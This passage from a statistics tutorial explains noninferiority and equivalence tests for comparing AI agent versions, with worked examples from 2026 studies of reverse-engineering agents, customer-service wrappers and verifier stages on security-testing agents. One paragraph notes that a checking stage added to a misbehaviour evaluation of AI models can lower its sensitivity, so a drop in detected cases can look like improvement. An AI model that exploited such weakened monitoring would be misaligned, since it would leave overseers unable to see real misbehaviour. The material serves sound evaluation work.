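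Suppose every run scores 0 or 100, and the true success rates are 90% for the old version and 80% for the new one. The average loss is exactly 10 points, so a valid 5% test with a 10-point margin should pass the new version at most 5% of the time. Adding the 10-point margin to the new version's scores raises its successes to 110, above every old run, and its failures to 10, above the old version's failures. With twenty runs per arm, the rank test on these shifted scores passes the new version in more than 90% of experiments.

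A permutation test on averages does better but still fails badly when twenty runs contain no failures. If both versions score 100 every time, the shift means the test compares twenty scores of 110 with twenty of 100. Only one of the 138 billion relabellings is this extreme, so the p-value is about 0.000000000007. But a version that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of twenty successes in a row, so the evidence is far weaker than that p-value implies.

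The shifted tests therefore suit scores that vary smoothly and stay away from the ends of the scale. If runs tend to either succeed or fail completely, the developer should set a margin for the success rate and test the counts of successes.

### Why Fisher's test does not fit a loss in percentage points

Fisher's test works because the two versions have the same success rate under its null hypothesis, so the rate cancels out of the formula. Under a null hypothesis of a 10-point loss, the versions have different rates, so swapping the labels changes the probability of the results.

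Fixing the total number of successes does not solve the problem. The distribution of successes between the arms then depends on the odds ratio, which is the new version's odds of success divided by the old version's. (The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.) A 10-point loss corresponds to many different odds ratios:

| Old success rate | New success rate | Odds ratio |
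|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.08 |

Since the developer doesn't know the old version's true rate, there is no single distribution from which to calculate the p-value.

### The unconditional exact test

An unconditional test handles a margin in percentage points by trying every possible success rate, as Boschloo's test does for a null hypothesis of no difference. Chan's version of the test ranks the possible tables with a statistic developed by Farrington and Manning:

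Z = (p̂ₙ − p̂ₒ + m) / √{[p̃ₙ(1 − p̃ₙ) + p̃ₒ(1 − p̃ₒ)]/20}

Here p̂ₙ and p̂ₒ are the observed success rates of the new and old versions, and m is the margin. The rates p̃ₙ and p̃ₒ are the pair that makes the data most probable if the new version is worse by exactly m. The numerator is how far the observed difference, p̂ₙ − p̂ₒ, is above −m, the largest unacceptable difference. The denominator is the standard error of the observed difference.

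Suppose both versions succeed in 18 of 20 runs and the margin is 20 points. The test then goes as follows:

1. Find the best-fitting pair of rates 20 points apart, which is 94.4% for the old version and 74.4% for the new one. The standard error is 0.110, so Z is 0.20/0.110, or 1.81.
2. Calculate Z for all 441 possible tables, and keep those with a value at least as high as the observed one. There are 206.
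3. Choose a true success rate for the old version, subtract 20 points to get the new version's rate, and add up the probabilities of the tables kept.
4. Repeat the third step for every possible old rate. The largest sum is the p-value.

| True rate, old version | True rate, new version | Probability of the tables kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 75% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 70% | 3.9% |
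| 80% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 50% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 40% | 3.9% |

The remaining old rates, from 60% down to 20%, give the same probabilities as those from 60% up to 100%. The maximum probability is 3.9%, so the p-value is 0.039. The developer can claim noninferiority at the 5% level but not at 2.5%. Losses larger than 20 points would make the 206 tables even less probable, so the test doesn't need to check them. Like Boschloo's test, this test assumes independent runs with a constant success rate in each arm.

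### A margin stated as an odds ratio

If the developer states the margin as an odds ratio, a conditional test works again. With t successes in total, the probability that the new version has x of them is proportional to

C(20, x) · C(20, t − x) · ψˣ,

where ψ is the smallest odds ratio that is still unacceptable. The formula is the same as Fisher's when ψ is 1. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities for the observed x and anything higher.

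If each arm has 18 successes, x can only range from 16 to 20. With ψ = 0.5, the p-value is 0.43. To reach 0.05, the developer would have to lower ψ to about 0.1, which would allow the success rate to drop from 90% to 47%. If every run in both arms succeeds, x can only be 20 and the p-value is 1 for any ψ.

The same odds ratio also means a different drop in success rate depending on the starting rate. Halving the odds lowers a success rate of 50% to 33%, but lowers 98% only to 96%. A margin set as an odds ratio may suit a team that thinks in terms of relative risk. If each extra failure does the same harm, the team should set the margin in percentage points and use the unconditional test.

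### The limit on two perfect arms

If both versions succeed in all twenty runs, a simple calculation gives the smallest margin that any valid test can support. Suppose that the old version never fails and the new one has a true success rate of 1 − δ, where δ is the margin. The loss is then just large enough to be unacceptable. Both arms are perfect with probability

(1 − δ)²⁰.

If the control agent always succeeds and the new agent's true success rate is lower by exactly the noninferiority margin, δ, the probability that both arms are perfect over twenty runs each is (1 − δ)^20. A test that declares noninferiority whenever both arms are perfect has a false-positive rate at least this high. For a 5% test, δ must therefore be at least 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percentage points. For a 2.5% test, it must be at least 16.8 points. With a 10-point margin, the false-positive rate would be at least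 12.2%.

No choice of statistic can get around this limit. A test can reach it by declaring noninferiority only when the new version never fails, whatever the old version does. A single failure in the new arm requires a considerably larger margin. If the old version never fails, any sensible 5% test that declares noninferiority with 19 successes out of 20 in the new arm needs a margin of at least 21.6 points.

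For smaller margins, the developer needs longer perfect records:

| Margin | Runs per arm, 5% level | Runs per arm, 2.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 29 | 36 |
| 5 points | 59 | 72 |
| 2 points | 149 | 183 |

The limit is also useful for checking software. For two perfect arms, the 90% version of Newcombe's interval, which combines a Wilson interval for each arm, runs from −11.9 to +11.9 points, so a developer who used it with a 12-point margin would claim noninferiority. But a version that fails 12% of the time succeeds in all twenty runs in 7.8% of experiments, so the test would not be valid at the 5% level.

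### How many runs a useful margin needs

Most agents fail sometimes, which makes the intervals wider. With 18 successes in each arm, the 95% Newcombe interval is about ±21 points and the 90% interval is about ±17. If the team can accept a loss of at most 10 points, the result is inconclusive at either level.

When both versions have the same true success rate p, the normal approximation gives the number of runs per arm as

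n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/m²

for noninferiority at a one-sided 5% level with 80% power. For equivalence, 1.28 again replaces 0.84.

| True rate in both arms | Margin | Noninferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 310 | 429 |
| 80% | 20 points | 50 | 69 |
| 80% | 10 points | 198 | 275 |
| 80% | 5 points | 792 | 1,097 |
| 90% | 20 points | 28 | 39 |
| 90% | 10 points | 112 | 155 |
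| 90% | 5 points | 446 | 617 |

With twenty runs per arm, a 10-point margin and a true success rate of 80% in both arms, the test has only about 20% power, so about four out of five experiments would fail to establish noninferiority even though the two versions are equally good.

Even a small real loss requires many more runs because it uses up part of the margin. If the old version's success rate is 80% and the new one's is 78%, a test with the 10-point margin needs about 321 runs per arm, up from 198 when both rates are 80%. A real improvement lowers the requirement to 79 runs per arm if the new version succeeds 85% of the time, and to 39 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Noninferiority is therefore much easier to establish for a change that makes the agent better as well as cheaper than for one that only makes it cheaper.

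Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if the two versions usually succeed or fail on the same tasks. Singh's formula from the study of compressed models gives 62 pairs for a 10-point margin if exactly one version succeeds on 10% of tasks. If the results in a pair are independent and each version succeeds 80% of the time, the versions disagree on 32% of tasks and the formula gives 198 again.

### Five runs against ten human experts

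An experiment with very few runs can establish noninferiority if the scores vary little and the margin is wide. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code. Each model ran five times at temperature 0 on each of two programs, RPC and Secrets. A language model marked the written answers against seven yes-or-no questions. The human reference for each program was the ten best of 48 participants, ranked by score divided by time.

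The margin was one point out of seven, and the test was a one-sided Welch test at the 5% level, with a correction for 18 comparisons.

| Model or group | Average on RPC | Average on Secrets | Noninferior to the top humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten humans | 6.7 | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | On both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | On both |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | On both |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | On neither |

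Doria and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group of frontier models. On RPC, the group's average was 1.5 points below the humans', with a lower confidence bound of −2.21, so the test did not establish noninferiority. On Secrets, the bound was −0.92, just inside the margin. The group result is weak evidence about any one model, because Gemini scored far below the other two.

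Welch's test is approximate, but an exact test leads to the same conclusion for GPT-5.5 Pro on RPC. The published averages and standard deviations imply that seven of the ten humans scored 7 and three scored 6, while the model scored 7 four times and 6 once. When one point is added to each of the model's scores, only 8 of the 3,003 ways to relabel the 15 results are as favourable to the model as the actual labelling, which gives a p-value of 0.003.

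As in the earlier example of an erratic agent, neither test can account for rare failures that did not occur in the sample. Suppose an agent scores 7 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its true average is 5.6, which is 1.1 points below the humans and therefore unacceptable. But it has a 33% chance of five perfect scores in a row, in which case it would pass either noninferiority test. The result for the three strong models is good evidence about their typical performance on these two programs, but five runs are not enough to show that they rarely fail badly.

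Doria and colleagues probably made the test harder for the models by selecting the top ten humans partly on the same scores they used in the comparison. Some of these people may have scored above their usual level by chance.

A second part of the study changed the form of the code the models saw. When the tools returned the original source code, the three strong models read less of each program. Their average score rose by 0.27 points on RPC (90% interval 0.01 to 0.53) and by 0.07 on Secrets (−0.32 to 0.45). Both intervals lie within the one-point margin set in the study's methods, so the scores were equivalent by that standard, although the RPC interval lies entirely above zero, which indicates a small gain.

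The study compared conditions using exact permutation tests with five runs per condition, for which the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252. In one set of 90 comparisons, 15 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the detections. All 15 had complete separation between the two conditions and an adjusted p-value of 0.0476. If only 14 had separated completely, the adjusted p-value would have been 0.051 and none would have been significant.

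### Fifteen tasks and a 10-point margin

In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used a margin that was much closer to the size of the noise. Among other things, they tested a wrapper that remembers which tool calls have failed and blocks similar calls on later tasks. They ran agents with and without it on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and declared a 10-point margin in advance.

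Six variants of the experiment gave 90 pairs of runs, but all six used the same 15 tasks. Shihab and colleagues therefore averaged the results for each task and resampled whole tasks. The estimated difference was zero, with an interval from −8.9 to +10.0 points. Analyzed separately, four of the six variants had intervals too wide to establish noninferiority.

The lower end of the pooled interval is inside the margin, so the wrapper would pass under a strict reading of the rule, but Shihab and colleagues concluded that the sample was not enough to certify noninferiority. Their caution seems right. One variant of the configuration fell by 13.3 points while another rose by 13.3, and averaging them hides that instability. Bootstrap intervals from so few tasks also tend to be too narrow.

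They estimate that a proper test would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks, or 150 to 1,500. In their comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two arms had different results on 5 of the 15 tasks. At that rate, Singh's formula gives about 210 tasks for a 10-point margin, near the low end of their range.

### Equivalence from three averages

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require tracking many exact steps. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across twelve models. They ran equivalence tests with a 5-point margin, each comparing the averages of three runs per condition at temperature 0. The tests supported the claim that the encouragement made no important difference, and Guo and colleagues describe the results as consistent with equivalence.

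For GPT-4o, accuracy went from 28.3% to 29.1%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7 points between runs. If the two runs in each pair were uncorrelated, the upper limit for the gain would be 0.8 + 2.92 × 1.43, or almost exactly 5 points. The factor of 2.92 is large because three differences are too few to estimate their spread well. An exact sign-flip test could not have established equivalence here, because three pairs cannot give a one-sided p-value below 0.125.

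Each condition covered 5,000 puzzles, and comparing the two conditions puzzle by puzzle would give a far more precise estimate for this set of puzzles than the three averages do.

Pairing can give narrow intervals when there are many questions. Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, tested a rule that lets a search agent skip most calls to a verifier, a model that decides whether the agent has found enough evidence to answer. They used 911 to 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and fixed their equivalence margins before the full experiment. The rule removed 62 to 93% of the calls, and every 95% interval for the change in accuracy was within ±1.2 points. Intervals this narrow imply that the rule changed whether the answer was correct on at most about 4% of questions.

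The 93% reduction in verifier calls came from a benchmark on which the agent answered only 8% of questions correctly and the verifier almost never signaled it to stop. Skipping those calls could hardly change the outcome, so Roh and Han base their main claim on the other two benchmarks, where the rule removed 62% and 68% of the calls.

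## Worked case: does a checking stage make an agent miss more?

An agent that searches software for security flaws also reports many problems that do not exist. To reduce these false alarms, a developer can add a checking stage, in which a second model reviews each finding and rejects those with weak evidence. The stage lowers sensitivity if it also rejects real flaws, or if it changes the agent's work so that the agent finds fewer of them.

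Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, tested a checking stage on a security-testing agent. In this stage, a model called the verifier checks each finding against the evidence, and acceptance rules written in ordinary code determine what happens to its verdicts and how severe a rating each finding may get. The targets were practice applications with deliberate flaws.

A pilot had five arms of three runs each, and every run with all the controls scored higher than every run without the checking stage. A clean separation like this, in either direction, occurs in 2 of the 20 ways to split six runs into two arms of three. Five arms give ten pairs to compare, so chance alone would produce one clean separation on average. Moutesidis discarded the pilot result and pre-registered two larger experiments, fixing the design, outcomes and tests in a dated document before the first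 run.

### Ten runs with the stage and ten without

One experiment compared ten runs with the whole stage and ten without it, all on a practice web shop called Juice Shop. Every run started from a fresh copy of the shop, and the order of the runs was random. The main outcome was the number of findings that the agent's software rejected before the report:

| Arm | Findings rejected in each run |
|---|---|
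| With the stage | 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 1, 10, 1, 2, 8 |
| Without the stage | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Readers can check the exact Mann–Whitney test by hand. All eight runs with zero rejections are in the arm without the stage, and the four runs with one rejection are split evenly between the arms. A relabelling is as extreme as the actual labelling only if the arm without the stage has all eight zeros and any two of the four runs with one rejection. Six of the 184,756 possible relabellings meet this condition, so the one-sided p-value is 0.00003.

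An agent without the stage has almost no way to reject findings, so this result confirms only that the stage was working, not that it rejected the right ones. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is more informative. Its median was 47.1% with the stage and 35.3% without it (one-sided p = 0.0087). A model from the same family as the agent judged which findings were real, without seeing the arm labels. Moutesidis treats these figures as provisional until people repeat the judgments.

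Moutesidis counted how many of 20 known flaws each run reported. The median share was 25% with the checking stage and 20% without it (two-sided p = 0.158). The experiment set no margin for how much loss in detection would be acceptable, and Moutesidis correctly says that the result is not evidence of equal detection.

### Forty runs in four arms

The larger experiment tested the verifier and the rules separately. It had four arms of ten runs each, five on Juice Shop and five on VAmPI, a small practice web service.

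| Arm | False findings rejected | True findings kept | Median precision, Juice Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 1.7% | 96.2% | 40.0% |
| Rules only | 0.0% | 100.0% | 31.2% |
| Verifier only | 17.5% | 98.9% | 44.4% |
| Both parts | 22.6% | 93.8% | 50.0% |

A few simple automatic checks ran in every arm, so even the agent with neither part rejected some findings. Moutesidis had registered five hypotheses:

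| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier alone leads to more rejections than neither part | Supported, one-sided p = 0.002 (0.004 after Holm's correction) |
| The verifier's effect on precision depends on the rules | Not detected, two-sided p = 0.72 |
| The rules prevent unsupported increases in severity | Untested |
| The full stage keeps at least 90% of true findings | Not established, lower bound 87.5% |
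| Detection of known flaws is the same to within one flaw | Identical medians |

The test of the verifier's effect on rejections was a stratified permutation test, which swaps arm labels only between runs on the same target. Five runs per arm on each of the two targets give 252 × 252 = 63,504 possible relabellings, more than enough to produce a p-value as small as 0.002.

The test for whether the verifier's effect depends on the rules (an interaction) was much weaker. Moutesidis had planned an exact count, but twenty runs on one target can be divided among four arms in about 11.7 billion ways, and combining two targets squares that number, so the paper used random relabellings. Exactness is also harder to guarantee here, because runs with and without the verifier are not exchangeable if the verifier changes precision by itself, even when there is no interaction. Precision on VAmPI was close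 to 100% in every arm, so a difference could appear only on Juice Shop. The p-value of 0.72 therefore does not settle whether the verifier and the rules interact.

The rules let a verifier raise a finding's severity only if it quoted the evidence word for word. No verifier in any arm tried to raise severity without a quote, so the hypothesis about severity went untested.

### How many true findings the full stage lost

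This time Moutesidis set a margin for the loss, requiring the full stage to keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence. The stage kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but the one-sided lower bound was 87.5%, so the experiment did not establish noninferiority. The stage could have lost at most three findings and still passed. If its true rate were exactly 90%, it would keep 76 or more of 81 findings about 17% of the time.

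A true rate of 93.8% would be acceptable under this margin, but showing that with 80% power would take about 330 true findings, four times as many as the experiment had. Even that number assumes that findings are independent, but the experiment's 81 came from only ten runs, and different runs often found the same flaws. The published bound therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

The published percentages imply that the agent with the full stage rejected 19 findings, 14 false and 5 true. At least one of the true findings was lost because the software had masked a detail in the evidence to protect login data, and the verifier rejected the finding when it could not quote that detail. The agent with neither part of the stage also lost some true findings, keeping 96.2% of them, so the observed extra loss with the full stage is about 2.4 percentage points.

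These figures cover only flaws that the agent had already proposed. To detect a change in what the agent looks for, Moutesidis again counted known flaws, and every arm had the same median count on each target. Equal medians are weak evidence of equivalence, because the median of five runs can stay the same even if two of them find nothing.

### An invented example with one planted flaw

In this invented example, a team plants a known flaw in a test system. The agent reports the flaw in 18 of 20 runs without the checking stage and in 16 of 20 with it. The team set a noninferiority margin of 10 percentage points in advance.

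There are six misses in total, four of them with the stage. Fisher's p-value is 0.33 one-sided and 0.66 two-sided, so the team has not detected a loss. The 95% Newcombe interval for the change runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 13. (The statistics pages of MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, note that Newcombe recommended this type of interval after comparing eleven methods.)

The experiment also fails to establish noninferiority. The observed loss equals the margin, so no sensible test could rule out a loss that large. But the interval includes gains too, so the team has not shown harm either.

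With twenty runs per arm, the experiment was unlikely to show whether the checking stage makes the agent miss more. If the stage lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%, a two-sided Boschloo's test detects the drop in only about 11% of experiments this size.

### What a lost 10 points would mean

A fall in detection sensitivity from 90% to 80% sounds modest, but it doubles the share of runs that miss the flaw. Repeating the search makes the relative difference larger:

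| Detection sensitivity | Missed in one run | Missed in all of three independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 57% | 43% | 8.0% |

The bottom row shows what would happen if sensitivity started at 90% and fell by 33 points, the largest loss inside the interval.

Repeated runs help much less if the stage consistently rejects the same kind of flaw. Suppose the agent alone finds each flaw 90% of the time, and the stage rejects the same ninth of the flaws in every run and none of the others. Average sensitivity is again 80%, but the chance that three runs all miss a randomly chosen flaw is about 11%, because more runs cannot recover a flaw that the stage always rejects.

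A clean result also becomes less reassuring as sensitivity falls. If 10% of systems contain the flaw and the agent never reports it where it is absent, a system with a clean result has a 1.1% chance of containing the flaw at a sensitivity of 90%. That chance is 2.2% at a sensitivity of 80% and 4.6% at 57%, although the clean reports would look the same in all three cases.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose a team adds a checking stage to an evaluation that looks for misbehaviour in AI models. If the stage lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the evaluation will report 11% fewer real cases for a model that behaves as before. The team can avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement in the model by running the evaluation with and without the stage on the same known cases.

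### Weighing fewer false alarms against an unknown loss

In the invented example, suppose the stage reduces false alarms by three per run, with a 95% interval of two to four. Each false alarm costs $50 of staff time, so the stage saves about $150 per run. If 10% of systems contain the flaw and a miss costs $10,000, each percentage point of lost sensitivity costs $10 per run.

| Change in detection sensitivity | Effect on the cost of misses, per run | Net effect of the stage, per run |
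|---|---|---|
| Gain of 13 points | Saves $130 | Saves $280 |
| Loss of 10 points | Costs $100 | Saves $50 |
| Loss of 15 points | Costs $150 | None |
| Loss of 33 points | Costs $330 | Costs $180 |

The benefit is well established, but the loss of sensitivity is so uncertain that the net effect could be positive or negative. A team that can tolerate an occasional miss could reasonably adopt the stage, since the observed result slightly favours it. If one missed flaw could be disastrous, a team should wait until it can rule out a large loss of sensitivity rather than rely on the average effect.

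Keeping the rejected findings in a separate list lowers the risk. Staff can review the accepted findings first, then check a random sample of the rejected ones. The team still gets much of the time saving, can recover some wrongly rejected findings, and collects data on how often the stage makes this mistake.

### A cheaper design using saved runs

If the stage only filters finished reports, the team can test it on saved runs instead of running a new arm. The team can apply the stage to the 18 runs in which the agent reported the planted flaw and count how often it rejects that finding. Comparing each report with its own filtered version removes the random variation in whether the agent finds the flaw, which causes most of the uncertainty in a comparison between separate arms.

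Suppose the stage rejects none of the 18. By the same calculation as for two perfect arms, the team can say with 95% confidence (one-sided) that the stage rejects less than 15.3% of such findings. More saved findings give a lower bound:

| True findings rejected | Upper bound with 18 findings | Findings needed for a 10% bound | Findings needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3% | 29 | 59 |
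| 1 | 23.8% | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 61 | 124 |

A filter that rejects a share r of true findings lowers sensitivity from s to s(1 − r), a loss of s × r. Since s cannot exceed 100%, the loss in percentage points is never larger than the rejection rate. A rejection rate below 10% therefore keeps the loss within a 10-point margin, whatever the agent's sensitivity before filtering.

An agent that finds the flaw 90% of the time needs about 32 runs to produce 29 true findings. Two separate arms would need about 112 runs each for the same margin at 80% power. A good checking stage can still fail under the saved-runs design. A stage that rejects 2% of true findings has only a 56% chance of rejecting none of 29, so the team should plan for more findings than the minimum and fix the number in advance.

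As with repeated runs on one task, 29 reports of the same flaw support a claim about that flaw but not about flaws in general.

Low rejection rates can also add up. Three filters in a row that each reject 5% of true findings together reject about 14%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly warns that its bounds do not limit small effects that accumulate over repeated use.

#### Filters tested on saved findings

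Several studies have applied filters to fixed sets of security findings with known answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android drivers from tools that inspect code without running it. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on similar warnings from Java projects. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used findings from a scanner that probes running web applications.

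| Filter | False findings rejected | Real flaws rejected |
|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (Li and colleagues) | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs (Li and colleagues) | 123 of 160 | 11 of 40 |
| GLM-4 with a specialised prompt (Sun and colleagues) | 10 of 21 | 16 of 70 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 (Xiong and Zhang) | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |

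The counts in the last row are calculated from the published percentages. Xiong and Zhang report that this agent identified 93.3% of false alarms, the highest share in their Java comparison, but it dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Their "recall" is the share of false alarms the agent identifies, so high recall does not mean high sensitivity to real vulnerabilities.

Overall accuracy can be equally misleading. Li and colleagues also tested a filter called BugLens, which classified 76.5% of the warnings correctly, compared with 71.0% for EVIDENT. BugLens scored higher even though it rejected 14 of the 40 real bugs, because the set had four times as many false alarms as bugs.

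EVIDENT is more cautious because a warning is harder to disprove than to confirm. One failing example confirms a bug, but dismissing a warning requires showing that no such example exists. In EVIDENT, a language model writes a small program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analysis tool tries to prove that the error cannot occur there. If the tool cannot prove this, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

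Rejecting none of 40 bugs gives an upper bound of 7.2% on the rejection rate, but this is probably too low. Li and colleagues had debugged EVIDENT's checks on the same 200 warnings, using another model, and 39 of the bugs came from one detection tool. The checks rejected none of the bugs with any of four models, which is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on the model, but repeating the test on the same 40 bugs doesn't give a sample of 160.

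The results from Sun and colleagues show why the saved findings need to include different kinds of flaw. Their filter kept all 36 real command injection and file inclusion flaws, so a test on those alone would have given an upper bound of 8.0% on the share of real flaws rejected. But the filter rejected 13 of 18 real SQL injection flaws.

### When saved runs give the wrong answer

Saved runs are unsuitable if the stage affects what the agent does next. An agent that sees a rejection may gather better evidence and report the flaw again, or it may give up on a promising lead. It may also run out of time because of the extra checking. Saved runs leave out these effects, so they can overestimate or underestimate the loss.

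Moutesidis's stage, for example, needs live runs in separate arms because a test on saved final reports would miss the repairs its verifiers make. In the twenty-run experiment, verifiers twice made the agent supply an exact quote before they restored a severity rating. In the forty-run experiment, verifiers also restored three real findings that the simple automatic checks had wrongly marked as false.

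The design can also fail when the stage collects its own evidence. Sun and colleagues' filter normally resends a web request and examines the new response. When they gave the model the scanner's stored responses instead, 8 decisions changed, and the filter rejected 7 of the 21 false findings, down from 10.

Replacing a component calls for a two-sided comparison, because the new component can succeed where the old one failed. *MemStrata* (2026), which describes a memory system for language models, reports a pre-registered test that replaced only the model that answers questions from saved evidence and kept the evidence identical. On 269 questions, the new model was right 240 times and the old one 246 times. Only the new model was right on 9 questions, and only the old one on 15. An exact McNemar test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.31, which does not establish a difference. The lower bound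 for the change was −5.4 points, outside the 3-point margin for noninferiority, so the result is unresolved even though both models had the same evidence.

### How to report the unresolved result

Researchers often misreport results like these, even in medicine, where noninferiority trials are common. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found misinterpreted results in 7% of the trial reports it reviewed, and conclusions that made no sense given the results in another 14%.

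A clear report gives both ends of the interval. If the team in the invented example reported only that the loss could be as large as 33 points, readers could not tell whether a gain was also possible. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* describes a trial comparing antibiotics with surgery for appendicitis, in which a one-sided interval hid a disadvantage for antibiotics of 27 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 33).

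The report should also compare the margin with the interval, not just with the observed change. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) pre-registered a rule that accepted a new controller if the observed success rate fell by no more than 2 points. All three model families passed, but the interval for Kimi extended to a loss of 5 points, so the Kimi data did not establish noninferiority.

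Shihab and colleagues provide a good model in their customer-service experiment. They describe the study as unresolved at its current scale and say that the wide intervals are not evidence of harm. The team in the invented example could write:

The agent reported the planted flaw in 18 of 20 runs without the checking stage and in 16 of 20 with it, a change of −10 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −33 to +13). Before the runs, we set a noninferiority margin of 10 points. The interval extends below −10 and includes zero, so we established neither noninferiority nor a loss. The stage reduced false alarms by three per run (95% interval two to four). These results apply to one planted flaw in one test system.

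Two shorter versions would be wrong:

| Faulty wording | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The checking stage reduced false alarms without affecting detection (p = 0.66)." | A high p-value does not show that detection stayed the same. The data are compatible with a loss of 33 points. |
| "The checking stage made the agent miss the flaw twice as often." | Misses rose from two to four in this sample, but the data are also compatible with a gain of 13 points. |
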